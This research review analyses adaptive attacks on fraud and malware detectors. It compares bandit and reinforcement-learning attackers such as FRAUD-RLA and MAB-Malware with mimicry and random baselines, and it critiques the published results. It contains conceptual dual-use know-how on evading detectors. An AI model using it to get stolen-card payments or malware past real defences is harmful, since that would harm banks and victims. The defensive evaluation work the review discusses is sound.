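A learner might have to choose between a known option that succeeds 60% of the time and an unknown one that has a 30% chance of a 90% success rate and a 70% chance of a 20% success rate. On average the unknown option succeeds 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time, so each try of it yields 0.19 fewer successes than the known option. If five tries are enough to tell which success rate it has, the trial loses 5 × 0.19 = 0.95 successes on average. There is a 30% chance that the unknown option is better, in which case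 the learner gains 0.3 successes on every later attempt, so the average gain is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 per attempt. Since 0.95/0.09 ≈ 10.6, the trial increases the expected number of successes only if at least 11 attempts remain after it.

Five tries don't quite establish whether the unknown option is good, because a good option can fail by chance. If the learner switches only after four or more successes in five, occasional mistakes raise the number of remaining attempts it needs to come out ahead from 11 to 12. A more important flaw in this plan is that it commits the learner to all five tries in advance, even though a failure on the first try lowers the probability that the unknown option is good from 30% to about 5%. A learner that returns to the known option at the first failure comes out ahead with only five attempts in total, compared with 17 under the fixed plan. With four attempts or fewer,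 it should use the known option throughout.

Russo and colleagues make the same point with a gambler who plays slot machines only until some friends arrive. If the gambler expects fewer plays than there are machines, there isn't time to try them all, so the gambler has to settle for the best of the first few. An exact solution exists when the options are independent and the run has the same chance of ending after every attempt. The learner computes a number for each option, called its Gittins index, from that option's results alone, and always picks the option with the highest index. This takes far more computation than Thompson sampling, and the solution no longer holds when the options are related.

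A rule with a good long-run guarantee can therefore perform poorly in a limited run. In the simulated website, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule lost about 1,220 clicks over the 20,000 visits, while a purely greedy version lost about 135. With so many items, the confidence bounds were far too optimistic, and the learner was still losing clicks to exploration when the simulation ended. Scaling the optimism down to a twentieth reduced the loss to about 115, but Russo and colleagues found that setting by running the simulation repeatedly, and a fraudster would have to use up cards to find it.

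FRAUD-RLA, the card attack by Lunghi and colleagues, shows how long the exploration phase can last. In its slowest start, against one type of model with the features from the payment terminal's history hidden, the attack got 12% of its first 300 payments through. Its average over 4,000 payments was 53%, and the intermediate figures suggest that about 61% of payments after the thousandth succeeded. An attacker with only 300 cards would have done most of the exploration but gained little from it.

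### Exploring through the spread of a policy

FRAUD-RLA explores by drawing each payment from a normal distribution, without using confidence bounds or explicit beliefs about success rates. The narrower the distribution, the less it explores and the more it exploits by repeating nearly the same payment.

Training changes the width as well as the centre. For a single feature with centre m and spread σ, a policy-gradient update after drawing the value a moves σ in proportion to

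advantage × ((a − m)² − σ²)/σ³,

where the advantage is how much better the attempt did than the critic predicted. Suppose the centre is 50 and the spread is 10, in arbitrary units. A surprising success at 55 is less than one spread from the centre, so it narrows the distribution. A surprising success at 70 widens it, and also pulls the centre upwards. Unexpected failures have the opposite effects. If successes cluster near the centre, the policy gradually stops exploring without anyone setting a schedule. A spread fixed by hand would go on costing successes at a constant rate, like ε-greedy exploration.

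Unlike Thompson sampling, the policy gradient doesn't keep track of uncertainty. If option A has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries and B is untried, Thompson sampling from a uniform prior chooses B with a probability of about 40%, the chance that B is better. The plain policy gradient, without a comparison level, lowers B's probability every time A succeeds, although A's successes give no information about B. A normal distribution can narrow in the same way around the first region that works, leaving a better region untested. PPO's clipping slows this down but doesn't prevent it. The update also doesn't depend on how many cards are left.

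Lunghi and colleagues argue that attacks which search around a single input have "no mechanism" for trading exploration against exploitation. Such attacks start over with every input. If each input takes 100 queries and only the last one succeeds, the average success rate is 1% after the first input and still 1% after the thousandth. Exploration in one search doesn't help later searches, so regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

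The criticism applies to attacks that start afresh each time. A local search that began from whatever had worked on earlier inputs would exploit past results, though crudely. Lunghi and colleagues also accept that an attacker can avoid the trade-off by modelling the target or its legitimate customers before the first attempt, which requires data but doesn't use up cards.

### Related options, changing rates and late answers

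The Lai–Robbins limit treats every option separately, and its sum grows with each option added. A payment amount can take too many values for a fraudster to try them all. Learning is possible only because similar payments tend to have similar chances of being accepted. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of a shop setting prices, where a customer who refuses one price would also have refused any higher one, so the shop learns about many prices from a single answer.

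Relations like these can make very large problems manageable. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter choosing among 184,756 routes. Thompson sampling quickly approached the best route, because each trip revealed the travel times on roads that many other routes shared. In a harder version, the learner got only a yes-or-no rating of the whole route, and the regret per trip still shrank towards zero. But the learner knew how the travel times on separate roads combined to produce the rating. Fraudsters have no such formula for the detector, and FRAUD-RLA's neural network has to learn from the results which payments resemble each other.

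Related options can make deliberate exploration unnecessary, and Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when they do for a finite set of possible reward patterns. The greedy rule is safe if knowing the true success rate of any worse option is enough to prove that it is worse. For instance, if two options' success rates must add up to 120%, a learner that measures one at 40% knows the other is 80%. Without this property, there is a "decoy", a wrong but possible account of all the options in which a worse option appears to be the best and has exactly the success rate that the learner observes for it. The greedy rule then has some chance, possibly very small, of staying with that option forever.

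Most of the standard structures that Slivkins and colleagues examined fail the test for almost every set of success rates, including structures that require only that similar options have similar rates. The greedy rule can succeed when the learner observes contexts that vary enough and the reward is a linear function of them, because the changing contexts force the learner to try different options. A stream of varied cards might provide some of a fraudster's exploration in this way, but nothing suggests that a fraud detector follows a linear formula.

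Thompson sampling can also explore inefficiently when the result of one option gives information about others. Suppose exactly one of many options always succeeds and the rest always fail, and an extra option gives a small reward whose size identifies the successful one. It makes sense to try the extra option first, but Thompson sampling never tries it because it cannot be the best option. Instead, it tries the others one at a time.

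The assumption of fixed success rates fails when the options change, for example when a bank retrains its classifier. Old results then become misleading, and a learner that gives them full weight may be slow to adjust. Russo and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling by pulling every belief slightly back towards its starting point at each attempt. With a pull of 1%, the past results behind a belief never carry more weight than about 100 fresh ones. In their simulations this version kept working as the rates drifted, while the standard version got worse. Because it has to keep exploring forever, its regret per attempt cannot fall to zero, and no other rule can guarantee zero regret per attempt while the rates keep drifting.

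Learners shouldn't always explore more when success rates change faster. In the example with the 60% option, a five-try trial needs at least 11 later attempts to make up for the successes lost during the trial. If the success rates were redrawn every ten attempts, the trial could never make up for that loss, and the learner would do better to explore less.

Late answers can't lower the best achievable regret, because a learner with immediate answers could always wait before using them. How much a delay raises regret depends partly on the learner's rule for choosing what to try. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, A has 3 successes and 1 failure and B is untried. If answers take five attempts to arrive and B always fails, the learner tries B about 1.7 times on average in the next five attempts, compared with 1.2 times if it sees each failure at once and A's record stays the same. A rule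 that always takes the highest upper confidence bound can do worse, because its calculation may not change without new answers, so it may choose B all five times.

When attempts are limited, the effect of delayed feedback depends on how long the delay is relative to the number of attempts. An attacker with 300 cards who gets each answer 100 attempts late makes the first 100 attempts without feedback and receives the last 100 answers after running out of cards.

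## Mimicry baselines and when the learner overtakes them

Regret compares a learner with its own best option, which nobody knows during a real attack. Another useful baseline is a mimic, an attacker that studies legitimate data beforehand, imitates it from the first attempt and ignores the results. Because the mimic uses no attempts on exploration, a learner that starts with no knowledge usually does worse at first and has to catch up before it runs out of cards.

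### From intrusion detection to bank fraud

The term "mimicry" comes from computer security. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied monitors that record the requests a program makes to the operating system and raise an alarm when the sequence looks abnormal for that program. An attacker who has taken over the program can try to hide harmful requests inside a sequence that the monitor accepts. Wagner and Soto credited this idea to earlier work by Wagner and Dean and demonstrated it against one published monitor. The attacker needs to know how the monitor works and roughly which sequences it treats as normal. Wagner and Soto considered both realistic, since the same software behaves much the same way on different machines.

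Bank customers differ from one another much more than copies of a program do. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tests mimicry against Banksealer, which profiles each customer's habits and ranks new transactions by how unusual and how large they are. The attacker infects a customer's computer and watches the customer's payments long enough to approximate this profile, then looks for the transfers that would steal the most money while a simulated copy of Banksealer still rates them as normal.

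The Banksealer evaluation used real transactions from a large Italian bank, including 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers, and added artificial frauds because the bank knew of none in the data. Banksealer detected up to 80% of the mimicry frauds, with a false-positive rate below 10%. The bank's analysts could check only 1% to 5% of transactions, so a false-positive rate near 10% would have given them more alarms than they could investigate.

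In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, published two years later, Carminati, Santini and colleagues called this the only earlier security evaluation of a fraud detector. Their attacker trained a surrogate detector, used it to screen candidate payments and submitted only those it accepted. Between 60% and 100% of the frauds got through, depending on the real detector. Knowing more about that detector made little difference unless the attacker knew everything about it. But even the least informed attacker had a month of the victim's payments and a separate set of bank transactions to train on.

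Lunghi and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the cardholder's history, so they compared FRAUD-RLA with the simpler form of mimicry. This method draws the features the attacker controls from a statistical model of genuine payments, without simulating the detector or imitating any particular customer. It needs no labelled data, because frauds are so rare that almost any sample of payments is nearly all genuine.

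### Two different moments

If the detector stays the same and the cards keep coming from the same population, every mimicry attempt has the same chance of success, p. In the earlier notation,

p = E[q(x_k, x_c)],

where q is the chance that a payment with known features x_k and controllable features x_c is accepted, and x_c is a random draw from the model of genuine payments. After N attempts the mimic has pN successes on average, with a typical chance variation of √(Np(1 − p)). With p = 66% and 300 cards, that is 198 successes, give or take about 8.

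A learner's chance of success changes as it learns. If it is s_t at attempt t, the learner's expected lead over the mimic after N attempts is

L(N) = (s₁ − p) + (s₂ − p) + … + (s_N − p).

If the learner starts below p and improves steadily, its lead L(N) is negative and keeps falling until s_t reaches p. From then on the learner is the better attacker, but it has fewer total successes until L(N) returns to zero, which is the overtaking point.

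Suppose a mimic succeeds 60% of the time, while a learner succeeds 20% of the time in its first 500 attempts and 80% of the time after that. The learner does better than the mimic from attempt 501, but by then it is 200 successes behind. It gains 0.2 successes per attempt, so it needs another 1,000 attempts to catch up, at attempt 1,500. If the attacker had only enough cards for 1,000 attempts, the mimic would have 600 successes and the learner 500.

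How long this takes depends mainly on how far the learner's final success rate exceeds p. If the learner settles at a rate s_∞ and loses K successes on the way there, compared with succeeding at that rate from the start, it overtakes after about

N ≈ K / (s_∞ − p)

attempts. K is the learner's regret measured against the policy it ends up with. If K = 200 and the final rate is 20 points above p, the learner overtakes after 1,000 attempts. With an advantage of 2 points it needs 10,000, and if its final rate is below p it never overtakes.

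FRAUD-RLA's published results are cumulative averages, which lag behind the current success rate because they still include the early failures. If the average is A₁ after N₁ attempts and A₂ after N₂, the success rate between those two points was

(N₂A₂ − N₁A₁) / (N₂ − N₁).

### The experiment

Lunghi and colleagues took their data from three sources. The first was a simulator in which customers make payments at terminals and some payments are frauds that follow set patterns. The meaning of each feature is known, so the researchers could separate features of the payment itself from summaries of the customer's or terminal's history.

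The second source was a widely used dataset from the data-science site Kaggle, containing about 250,000 real payments that European cardholders made in September 2013. To protect privacy, its publishers had replaced most of the features with mathematical combinations of the original ones. This makes it impossible to tell which features a fraudster could control, so Lunghi and colleagues chose the controllable ones at random.

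The third source was a generator from the programming library SKLearn that creates artificial classification problems with clusters of points instead of payments. The easy problem had 16 features and two well-separated classes with one cluster each. The intermediate one had 64 features and eight clusters per class, again well separated. The hard one also had 64 features, but 16 clusters per class and little separation.

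That makes five datasets, each with equal numbers of frauds and genuine cases. For each dataset, Lunghi and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network. They added a rule that rejected payments with extreme feature values, so that an attacker could not succeed just by submitting absurd numbers. The forest and the network did about equally well in ordinary tests on most datasets. On the simulated payments, for example, the forest caught 82% of frauds and the network 81%. The exception was the hard artificial problem, where the forest caught 74% and the network 83%.

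The mimic used one of four distributions: a uniform distribution, separate normal distributions for each feature, a joint normal distribution that includes the correlations between features, or a mixture of ten joint normal distributions. Lunghi and colleagues fitted each one first to 1,000 observations and then to the whole training set, using only genuine payments. They compared FRAUD-RLA with the version of mimicry that performed best in each setting.

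The settings differed in how much the attacker controlled and knew. In the simulated payments, the customer features and the terminal features could each be controllable, known but fixed, or unknown, which gives nine combinations. The other four datasets each had eight combinations, with between none and three quarters of the features outside the attacker's control. With two detectors per dataset, there were 82 comparisons in total. Lunghi and colleagues measured average success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, but for the artificial problems they published only the result after 4,000.

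### How well mimicry worked

When it controlled every feature, the best mimic got 86% of its simulated payments past the forest and 90% past the network. On the Kaggle payments, the figures were 99% and 94%. It always succeeded on the easy and intermediate artificial problems.

These results also suggest that the rule against extreme values was less strict than it sounds. Lunghi and colleagues say it rejected any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of training values. The Kaggle payments have 30 features, and if each had an independent 10% chance of being extreme, only about 4% of imitations would have passed. Either the rule was looser than described or the best mimicry model rarely produced extreme values.

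Mimicry succeeded much less often when the attacker could not control some features. Against the forest on simulated payments, its success rate fell from 86% to 66% without control of the customer features, to about 57% without the terminal features, and to 26% without either group. The features the attacker could not control were probably copied from recorded frauds, since the published procedure includes a set of fraudulent transactions in its inputs. A mimic that controls fewer features would then produce payments more like ordinary frauds, of which the forest missed 18% in the standard test. Results on the easy artificial problem fit this explanation. The forest missed almost no frauds there in testing, and a mimic that controlled only a quarter of the features succeeded in only 1% to 3% of its attempts.

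On simulated payments, fitting the mimic to the full training set instead of 1,000 observations never changed its success rate by more than 3 percentage points. The choice of distribution mattered much more. With full control against the forest, the mixture had an 85% success rate after fitting to 1,000 observations, while the separate normal distributions had 67%.

Whenever the attacker could not control the customer features, the uniform distribution did at least as well as the other three, even though it ignores the correlations between features and how often each value occurs. The detector classifies the whole payment, but the mimic can imitate only part of it, so resembling genuine payments is only an indirect way to get past the detector.

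### When FRAUD-RLA overtook

The table shows five contrasting cases. The last column gives the learner's success rate between attempts 1,001 and 4,000, calculated from the published averages.

| Data and detector | Outside the attacker's control | Learner, first 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry | Learner, attempts 1,001–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | Customer features, unknown | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
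| Simulated, forest | Nothing | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% | 88% |
| Simulated, forest | Customer and terminal features, unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| Simulated, network | Customer and terminal features, unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% | 98% |
| Kaggle, forest | Nothing | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% | 91% |

In the first case, the learner had 96 successes after 300 attempts, while the average mimic had 198. Between attempts 301 and 1,000, the learner succeeded about 68% of the time, slightly above the mimic's 66%. If the learner's success rate was rising steadily, it had become the better attacker before attempt 1,000, but after 1,000 attempts it still had fewer total successes, 570 to the mimic's 660.

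Over the next 3,000 attempts the learner's success rate averaged about 80%, so it gained on the mimic by nearly 0.14 successes per attempt. At a constant rate, it would have made up the remaining 90 successes in about 660 attempts and overtaken the mimic near attempt 1,660. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, this estimate ranges from about 1,550 to 1,800. If the learner was still improving during this period, it overtook the mimic somewhat later.

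A smooth learning curve gives a similar answer. One simple curve that reproduces all three published averages is

s_t = 0.80 − 0.73e^(−t/333).

On this curve, the learner's success rate starts near 7% and rises towards 80%. It passes the mimic's 66% at about attempt 550, when the learner is about 120 successes behind, and the learner takes the lead in total successes at about attempt 1,700. Many other curves would fit the three averages equally well, but on any realistic one the learner's success rate passes the mimic's long before its total does.

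With full control of the simulated payments, the learner still trailed the mimic after 4,000 attempts, by 3,000 successes to 3,440. Over the last 3,000 attempts, it succeeded about 88% of the time, slightly above the mimic's 86%, so it had probably become the better attacker by then. But it is impossible to say when its total would overtake the mimic's. At that average rate, it would need about 30,000 attempts, though rounding alone could put its advantage anywhere between 0.3 and 3 percentage points. If its success rate instead followed the type of curve used in the first case, that rate would level off at almost 100%, and the learner would overtake the mimic at about attempt 7,300. The only firm conclusion is that the learner could not catch up before about attempt 7,100, even if it never failed again.

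On the Kaggle payments, the learner with full control started well but stopped improving. It succeeded about 91% of the time both between attempts 301 and 1,000 and between attempts 1,001 and 4,000. The mimic succeeded 99% of the time, so at this rate the learner would fall further behind with every attempt.

FRAUD-RLA draws its payments from a joint normal distribution, so it could in principle have learned to copy a mimic that used one. On the simulated payments with full control, though, the joint normal mimic got 84% of its payments past the forest and 90% past the network, while FRAUD-RLA averaged 75% and 89%. FRAUD-RLA had to find a good distribution from yes-or-no answers, without the data the mimic used to estimate its own.

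Lunghi and colleagues published intermediate averages for 34 of the 82 comparisons. The learner was ahead of the mimic after 300 attempts in 20 of them. It overtook the mimic in six more between attempts 1,000 and 4,000, but in none between 300 and 1,000. In the remaining eight, it was still behind at the end. Its later success rate was clearly higher than the mimic's in three of those eight, so it might have overtaken the mimic with more attempts. In four, the later rates were too close to tell which was higher, and in the Kaggle case above, the learner's was clearly lower.

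The learner was therefore either ahead early or needed well over a thousand attempts to overtake the mimic, depending largely on the detector. On the simulated payments, the mimic led against the forest in all nine settings after both 300 and 1,000 attempts, while the learner led against the network in eight of nine. FRAUD-RLA was therefore ahead early in only eight of these 18 settings, although Lunghi and colleagues conclude from the simulated payments that it surpasses the baselines from early rounds in most settings.

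### All 82 comparisons

After 4,000 attempts, the learner was ahead in 59 comparisons, tied in two and behind in 21. Whether it was ahead depended mostly on how much the attacker could control.

| Features outside the attacker's control | Learner ahead | Tied | Mimicry ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all datasets | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Terminal features, simulated payments | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Customer features, simulated payments | 4 | 0 | 0 |
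| Both groups, simulated payments | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter, other datasets | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Half, other datasets | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Three quarters, other datasets | 14 | 2 | 0 |

These counts don't support Lunghi and colleagues' conclusion that FRAUD-RLA was "consistently beating the baselines". Mimicry won about a quarter of the comparisons, including nine of the ten in which the attacker controlled every feature. Elsewhere they acknowledge that mimicry does better when the classes are clearly separated and the attacker controls every feature. They consider such cases very unlikely in practice, which is reasonable, since a fraudster with a stolen card can't change its payment history. But when the attacker controlled three quarters of the features, mimicry still won half of the comparisons on the Kaggle and artificial data.

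The learner's advantage under limited control comes mostly from the mimic getting worse. Against the forest on the Kaggle payments, removing half the features from the attacker's control reduced the best mimic's success rate from 99% to between 65% and 71%, while the learner's fell only from 91% to about 90%. The learner can search for values of the controllable features that pass in combination with the fixed ones. The mimic draws those values from the same distribution whatever the rest of the payment looks like, without using even the fixed features it can observe.

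Mimicry's largest wins were on the intermediate artificial problem against the forest. With full control, the mimic always succeeded and the learner averaged 53%. The learner had to choose values for 64 features at once from a normal distribution. To define that distribution, the policy network had to produce 4,160 numbers for each payment, made up of 64 centres and a 64-by-64 table of spreads and correlations, and it had only 4,000 answers to learn from. The size of the task does not fully explain the result, because the hard problem also had 64 features and there the learner averaged 74% and narrowly beat the mimic. The forest in that problem made many more mistakes.

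Some of the learner's 59 wins were small. In 13 of the 82 comparisons, the two attackers were within 2 percentage points of each other, and the published tables give no error ranges. Without those 13, the learner won 52 and mimicry 17. In the two ties, each attacker got only 1% to 3% of its attempts through. One win looks like a misprint. Against the network on the easy artificial problem, the reported mimicry rate was 97% and the learner's improvement was 4 points, which adds up to 101%. Even with the most favourable rounding, the learner would have had to succeed on all 4,000 attempts, including the ones it used to learn.

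The 82 comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same five datasets and ten detectors. On the simulated payments, making a feature known instead of unknown changed almost nothing, because the mimic ignores known features and the simulator creates customers and terminals independently. The four settings in which neither group was controllable are therefore effectively one test repeated four times. Averaging together settings that leave the attacker the same features, or the same share of features, reduces the 82 comparisons to 40. The learner wins 25 of these, ties one and loses 14, so its share of wins drops from 72% to about 63%.

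### Equal test scores, unequal resistance

The type of detector mattered almost as much as control. The learner beat the mimic in 34 of the 41 comparisons on networks and 25 of the 41 on forests. The margins differed even more, with the learner's success rate exceeding the mimic's by more than 50 points in 17 of the network comparisons but by at most 34 points on forests.

Ordinary test results did not show how differently the two detectors would hold up against the learner. On the simulated payments, they caught almost the same share of frauds. But when the learner controlled neither customer nor terminal features, it got an average of 28% of its attempts past the forest and 97% past the network. On the easy artificial problem, both detectors scored perfectly in testing. With three quarters of the features out of its control, the learner got at most 3% of its attempts past the forest and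 about 96% past the network.

A standard test measures how well a detector recognises the frauds in a dataset, whereas the learner looks for payments that may be unlike any in the dataset. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that random forests are more robust, which agrees with earlier research they cite, but they do not test why. One possible reason is that a forest's score stops changing once a feature moves beyond the values at which its trees split the data. In a neural network, a few features can sometimes keep changing the score until they outweigh all the others.

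In the network results, the learner succeeded more often when it controlled fewer features. It averaged 89% with full control of the simulated payments but 97% when it could set neither the customer nor the terminal features. Part of this difference comes from faster learning, because there are fewer features to set. But the difference persisted after the first 1,000 attempts, when the rates were about 90% and 98%. The rule against extreme values may be responsible, because the learner's choices are partly random and each additional feature it sets gives it another chance to pick a value that the rule rejects.

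In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show that the value of control over features also varies between datasets. They attacked a neural network with full knowledge of its workings, first allowing changes to any feature and then only to those a real attacker could plausibly influence. With this restriction, the average number of valid records that changed the network's verdict fell from 94 to 4 on a set of online payments but rose from 2,071 to 2,832 on a set of consumer loans.

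Zeng and colleagues explain that the payment model relied mostly on features outside the attacker's control, while the loan model relied on information that borrowers supply themselves. The rise in the loan data is probably due to fewer invalid records. Before the restriction, more than a fifth of the altered loan records broke the data's own consistency rules and could not count as successes. After it, every altered record was valid. The share of features an attacker controls, which Lunghi and colleagues varied, is therefore only a rough guide to an attacker's success, because much depends on which features they are.

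*FraudBench* also complicates the conclusion about forests. In black-box tests that ignored whether the altered records were valid, boosted decision trees (another way of combining many trees) separated frauds from genuine cases better than a neural network on three of four datasets, but worse on the online payments. Boosted trees are not random forests, and Zeng and colleagues measured how well the detector ranked cases, not how many attacks succeeded. Still, the results suggest that a bank could not assume a tree-based detector would resist attacks better on its own data.

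### Whether the comparison was fair

Several features of the experiment favoured mimicry. Lunghi and colleagues gave the mimic genuine payments that the learner never saw, and they used the same learning settings for FRAUD-RLA on every dataset. They also compared FRAUD-RLA with whichever of the four mimicry distributions turned out to work best, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance.

To estimate the effect of this hindsight on the simulated payments, suppose the mimic picked one of the four distributions at random and fitted it to 1,000 observations. With full control, it would succeed 76% of the time on average against the forest and about 80% against the network, compared with 75% and 89% for the learner over 4,000 attempts. The learner lost four of the 18 comparisons on these payments to the best mimic, but it would lose only one to a randomly chosen mimic, by one percentage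 point.

Other features favoured the learner. The mimic was much simpler than the one Carminati and colleagues used against Banksealer, so beating it is weak evidence about attackers who can watch their victims. The detector stayed the same for all 4,000 attempts, which helps the learner more than the mimic because the learner gets most of its successes late. In the first case in the table, the learner would have finished ahead after 4,000 attempts but behind if the bank had replaced the detector after the first 1,000. Finally, 4,000 attempts require a lot of stolen cards. A fraudster with 1,000 would have done better with the best mimic in every setting against the forest on simulated payments.

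The effect of balancing the data is harder to judge. Lunghi and colleagues say that class balance does not directly affect FRAUD-RLA, and they trained the mimic only on genuine payments so that imbalance would not harm it either. But balance does affect the detector, because a bank that sees very few frauds would normally set its detector to flag far fewer payments. That should let more attempts by both attackers through, which would raise both p and the learner's success rate and could move the overtaking point in either direction.

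Balancing also makes it unclear how much data the Kaggle detectors were trained on. Zeng and colleagues use the same Kaggle data and report that 0.17% of payments are frauds, which is fewer than 500 payments. If Lunghi and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding genuine payments, they had fewer than 1,000 payments left for training and testing together. A detector trained on so few examples might have weaknesses that one trained on a bank's full records would not.

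No independent replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026. *FraudBench* tested neither mimicry nor a reinforcement learner. Lunghi's thesis presents FRAUD-RLA as one example of a family of attacks and as a tool for assessing detectors. A later book chapter by Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) reviews attacks on fraud detection and possible research directions. Neither summary mentions a new test against mimicry. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) models how real fraudsters adjust their payments after each response, with the aim of training better detectors, but it does not compare learning with mimicry.

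## Whether learning beats random tries and fresh searches

A mimic needs legitimate data before it starts, but two simpler kinds of attacker do not. A random attacker picks its changes by chance, without using the detector's earlier answers. A fresh search uses those answers but starts over with each new input. If a trained agent does no better than these two, its success doesn't come from what it learned.

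In malware experiments, an attack's success often comes from the list of modifications the agent can choose from, rather than from learning. Researchers put changes on this list because they expect detectors to react to them, so even a random choice from it draws on their knowledge. McFadden and colleagues complain that papers often introduce a new list together with a new way of choosing from it, so readers can't tell which improved the results. Comparing the learned attacker with a random one that uses the same list separates the two effects.

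### The first malware agents

Anderson and colleagues made this comparison in their 2018 paper. They trained four agents on different collections of malware, allowing each agent 50,000 modifications. They then tested each agent on 200 files that were not in its training set, with at most ten modifications per file.

| Files | Trained agent | Random choice | Median modifications per success, agent | Median modifications per success, random |
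|---|---|---|---|---|
| General malware | 24% | 23% | 2 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% | 4 | 5.5 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The agents' advantage averages 1.5 percentage points. With 200 files each, two equally good attackers would typically differ by 3 or 4 points by chance, or somewhat less if both succeed on the same easy files. The agents did better in all four collections, but this would happen about one time in sixteen even if they had no real advantage.

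Learning shows more clearly in the number of modifications the agent needed to succeed, which was lower than the random attacker's in three of the four collections. The agent had learned which changes the detector handled badly, but the random attacker, with ten tries per file, usually found the same weakness a little later.

Some of these successes were not real attacks, because the modified files no longer worked. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the files and found that only eight still did. A sample that small is compatible with a true share of working files anywhere from about 44% to 97%. When Song and colleagues later applied single modifications from the same tool to 50 malware samples, only 37% of the resulting files still behaved like the originals. The evasion rates in the table are therefore too high for both attackers, though this doesn't explain why the rates are so close.

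Anderson and colleagues also uploaded modified files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. For general malware, the median number of products that flagged a file was 54 out of 65 before modification, 26 after the agent's changes, and 16 after random changes. Random changes also led to fewer detections than the agent's changes for ransomware and Virut, but slightly more for the adware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) suggests, based on the general malware result, that the learned policy did not carry over well to commercial products.

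A later experiment found the same pattern. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) rewrote most of Anderson and colleagues' tool. When they tested each of the old tool's modifications on 100 harmless programs, between 4 and 100 of the programs still worked normally, depending on the modification. Their own agent received only the detector's labels, and its summary of each file did not use the target's features. It got 54% of files past the detector it had trained against, but an average of 2.3% past leading antivirus products. Random modifications got 11.7% past the same products.

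An agent that trains against one detector learns that detector's weaknesses and uses its few modifications to exploit them. Random choice draws from the whole list of modifications, including some that matter more to other detectors. An agent can therefore do well on new files against the detector it trained on, but do worse than random choice against a different detector.

### Why the early agent learned so little

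Song and colleagues' own attack, MAB-Malware, was much more successful. They tested it on two research models with 5,000 malware files. It got 97.7% of the files past MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and 74.4% past Ember, a tree-based model. A genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best candidates, reached 63.6% and 50.0%. Anderson and colleagues' agent had the lowest success rate of the three, and it did almost equally well with its learning switched off.

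The three tools used different lists of modifications, so these results don't show that learning made the difference. Song and colleagues therefore gave several methods the same list. Their learner, which uses Thompson sampling, beat random choice by a wide margin. A tree search that planned sequences of modifications also learned from its results, but it barely beat random choice.

Song and colleagues blame the older agent's failure partly on the size of its search. The agent treated each partly modified file as a new situation with its own best next step, so it had to learn about sequences of modifications, and 60 tries were far too few to explore all the possible sequences. They found that most evasions needed only one or two modifications and that the order rarely mattered. Their learner therefore has far less to learn, because it estimates a single success rate for each modification,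 whatever came before it.

The older agent's other problem was that it credited every modification in a successful sequence, including those that had done nothing. Suppose there are thirty abstract options, each sequence contains ten random picks, and only option A has any effect. Sequences that include A succeed half the time. Option B is useless, but 26% of the sequences that include B also include A, so about 13% of the sequences with B succeed. An agent that credits the whole sequence will estimate that B, like the other 28 useless options, works about 13% of the time.

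To prevent this, MAB-Malware checks which modifications it can remove from each successful file without the detector flagging the file again, and credits only the essential ones. It also stores the exact version of a modification that worked and can reuse it on later files, whereas the older agent drew the details at random each time. Song and colleagues made all of these changes together, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

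The removal checks are extra queries, which the published procedure does not count towards the limit on attempts. This might not matter to a malware author, but a card fraudster who wanted to test an accepted payment with one feature removed would have to make another payment. The accounting is otherwise strict, because MAB-Malware has no separate training phase and its success rates therefore include the files on which it was still learning.

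Learning helped less against three commercial antivirus products, in tests with 1,000 files. MAB-Malware's success rates ranged from 32% to 48%. It beat random choice by 8 to 9 points on two products. On the third, their final success rates were almost equal, and MAB-Malware was only faster at the start. Random choice achieved at least 70% of MAB-Malware's success rate on every product. Song and colleagues infer that the third product relied mainly on signatures, which are fixed patterns taken from known malware. If many small changes can break a signature, a random attacker will soon find one, so learning can only save time.

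### Learning that does worse than chance

In *MERLIN*, Quertier, Marais and colleagues (2022) compared two learning agents with random choice on four detectors. One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each modification and takes the one with the highest estimate. The other used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which samples each modification from learned probabilities. They used 500 test files for each research detector but only 50 for the commercial product because it was so slow.

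| Detector | DQN | REINFORCE | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | 67% | 80% | 25% |
| MalConv | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Greyscale (treats the file as a picture) | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Commercial product | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Learning helped most on Ember, where random choice did worst. The paper's introduction gives REINFORCE's rate on Ember as 74%, which is still far above 25%. Learning could help little on the greyscale detector because random choice already succeeded 90% of the time. The gains come partly from experience with earlier files and partly from the scores that the three research models gave the agents during training, which random choice does not use. A fresh search that used the scores on each file separately would have been a fairer baseline.

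Against the commercial product, which returned only labels, the DQN agent did worse than chance. It evaded the product 61% of the time in training, while it was still trying a variety of modifications. In testing it used only the one that looked best, and its success rate fell to 30%. Quertier and colleagues explain that the reward arrived only with the last modification before a success, so the agent may have credited that one when an earlier one was mainly responsible. Anderson and colleagues' agent had the opposite problem of spreading credit too widely. REINFORCE continued to use several modifications, and its success rate rose from 63% in training to 70% in testing.

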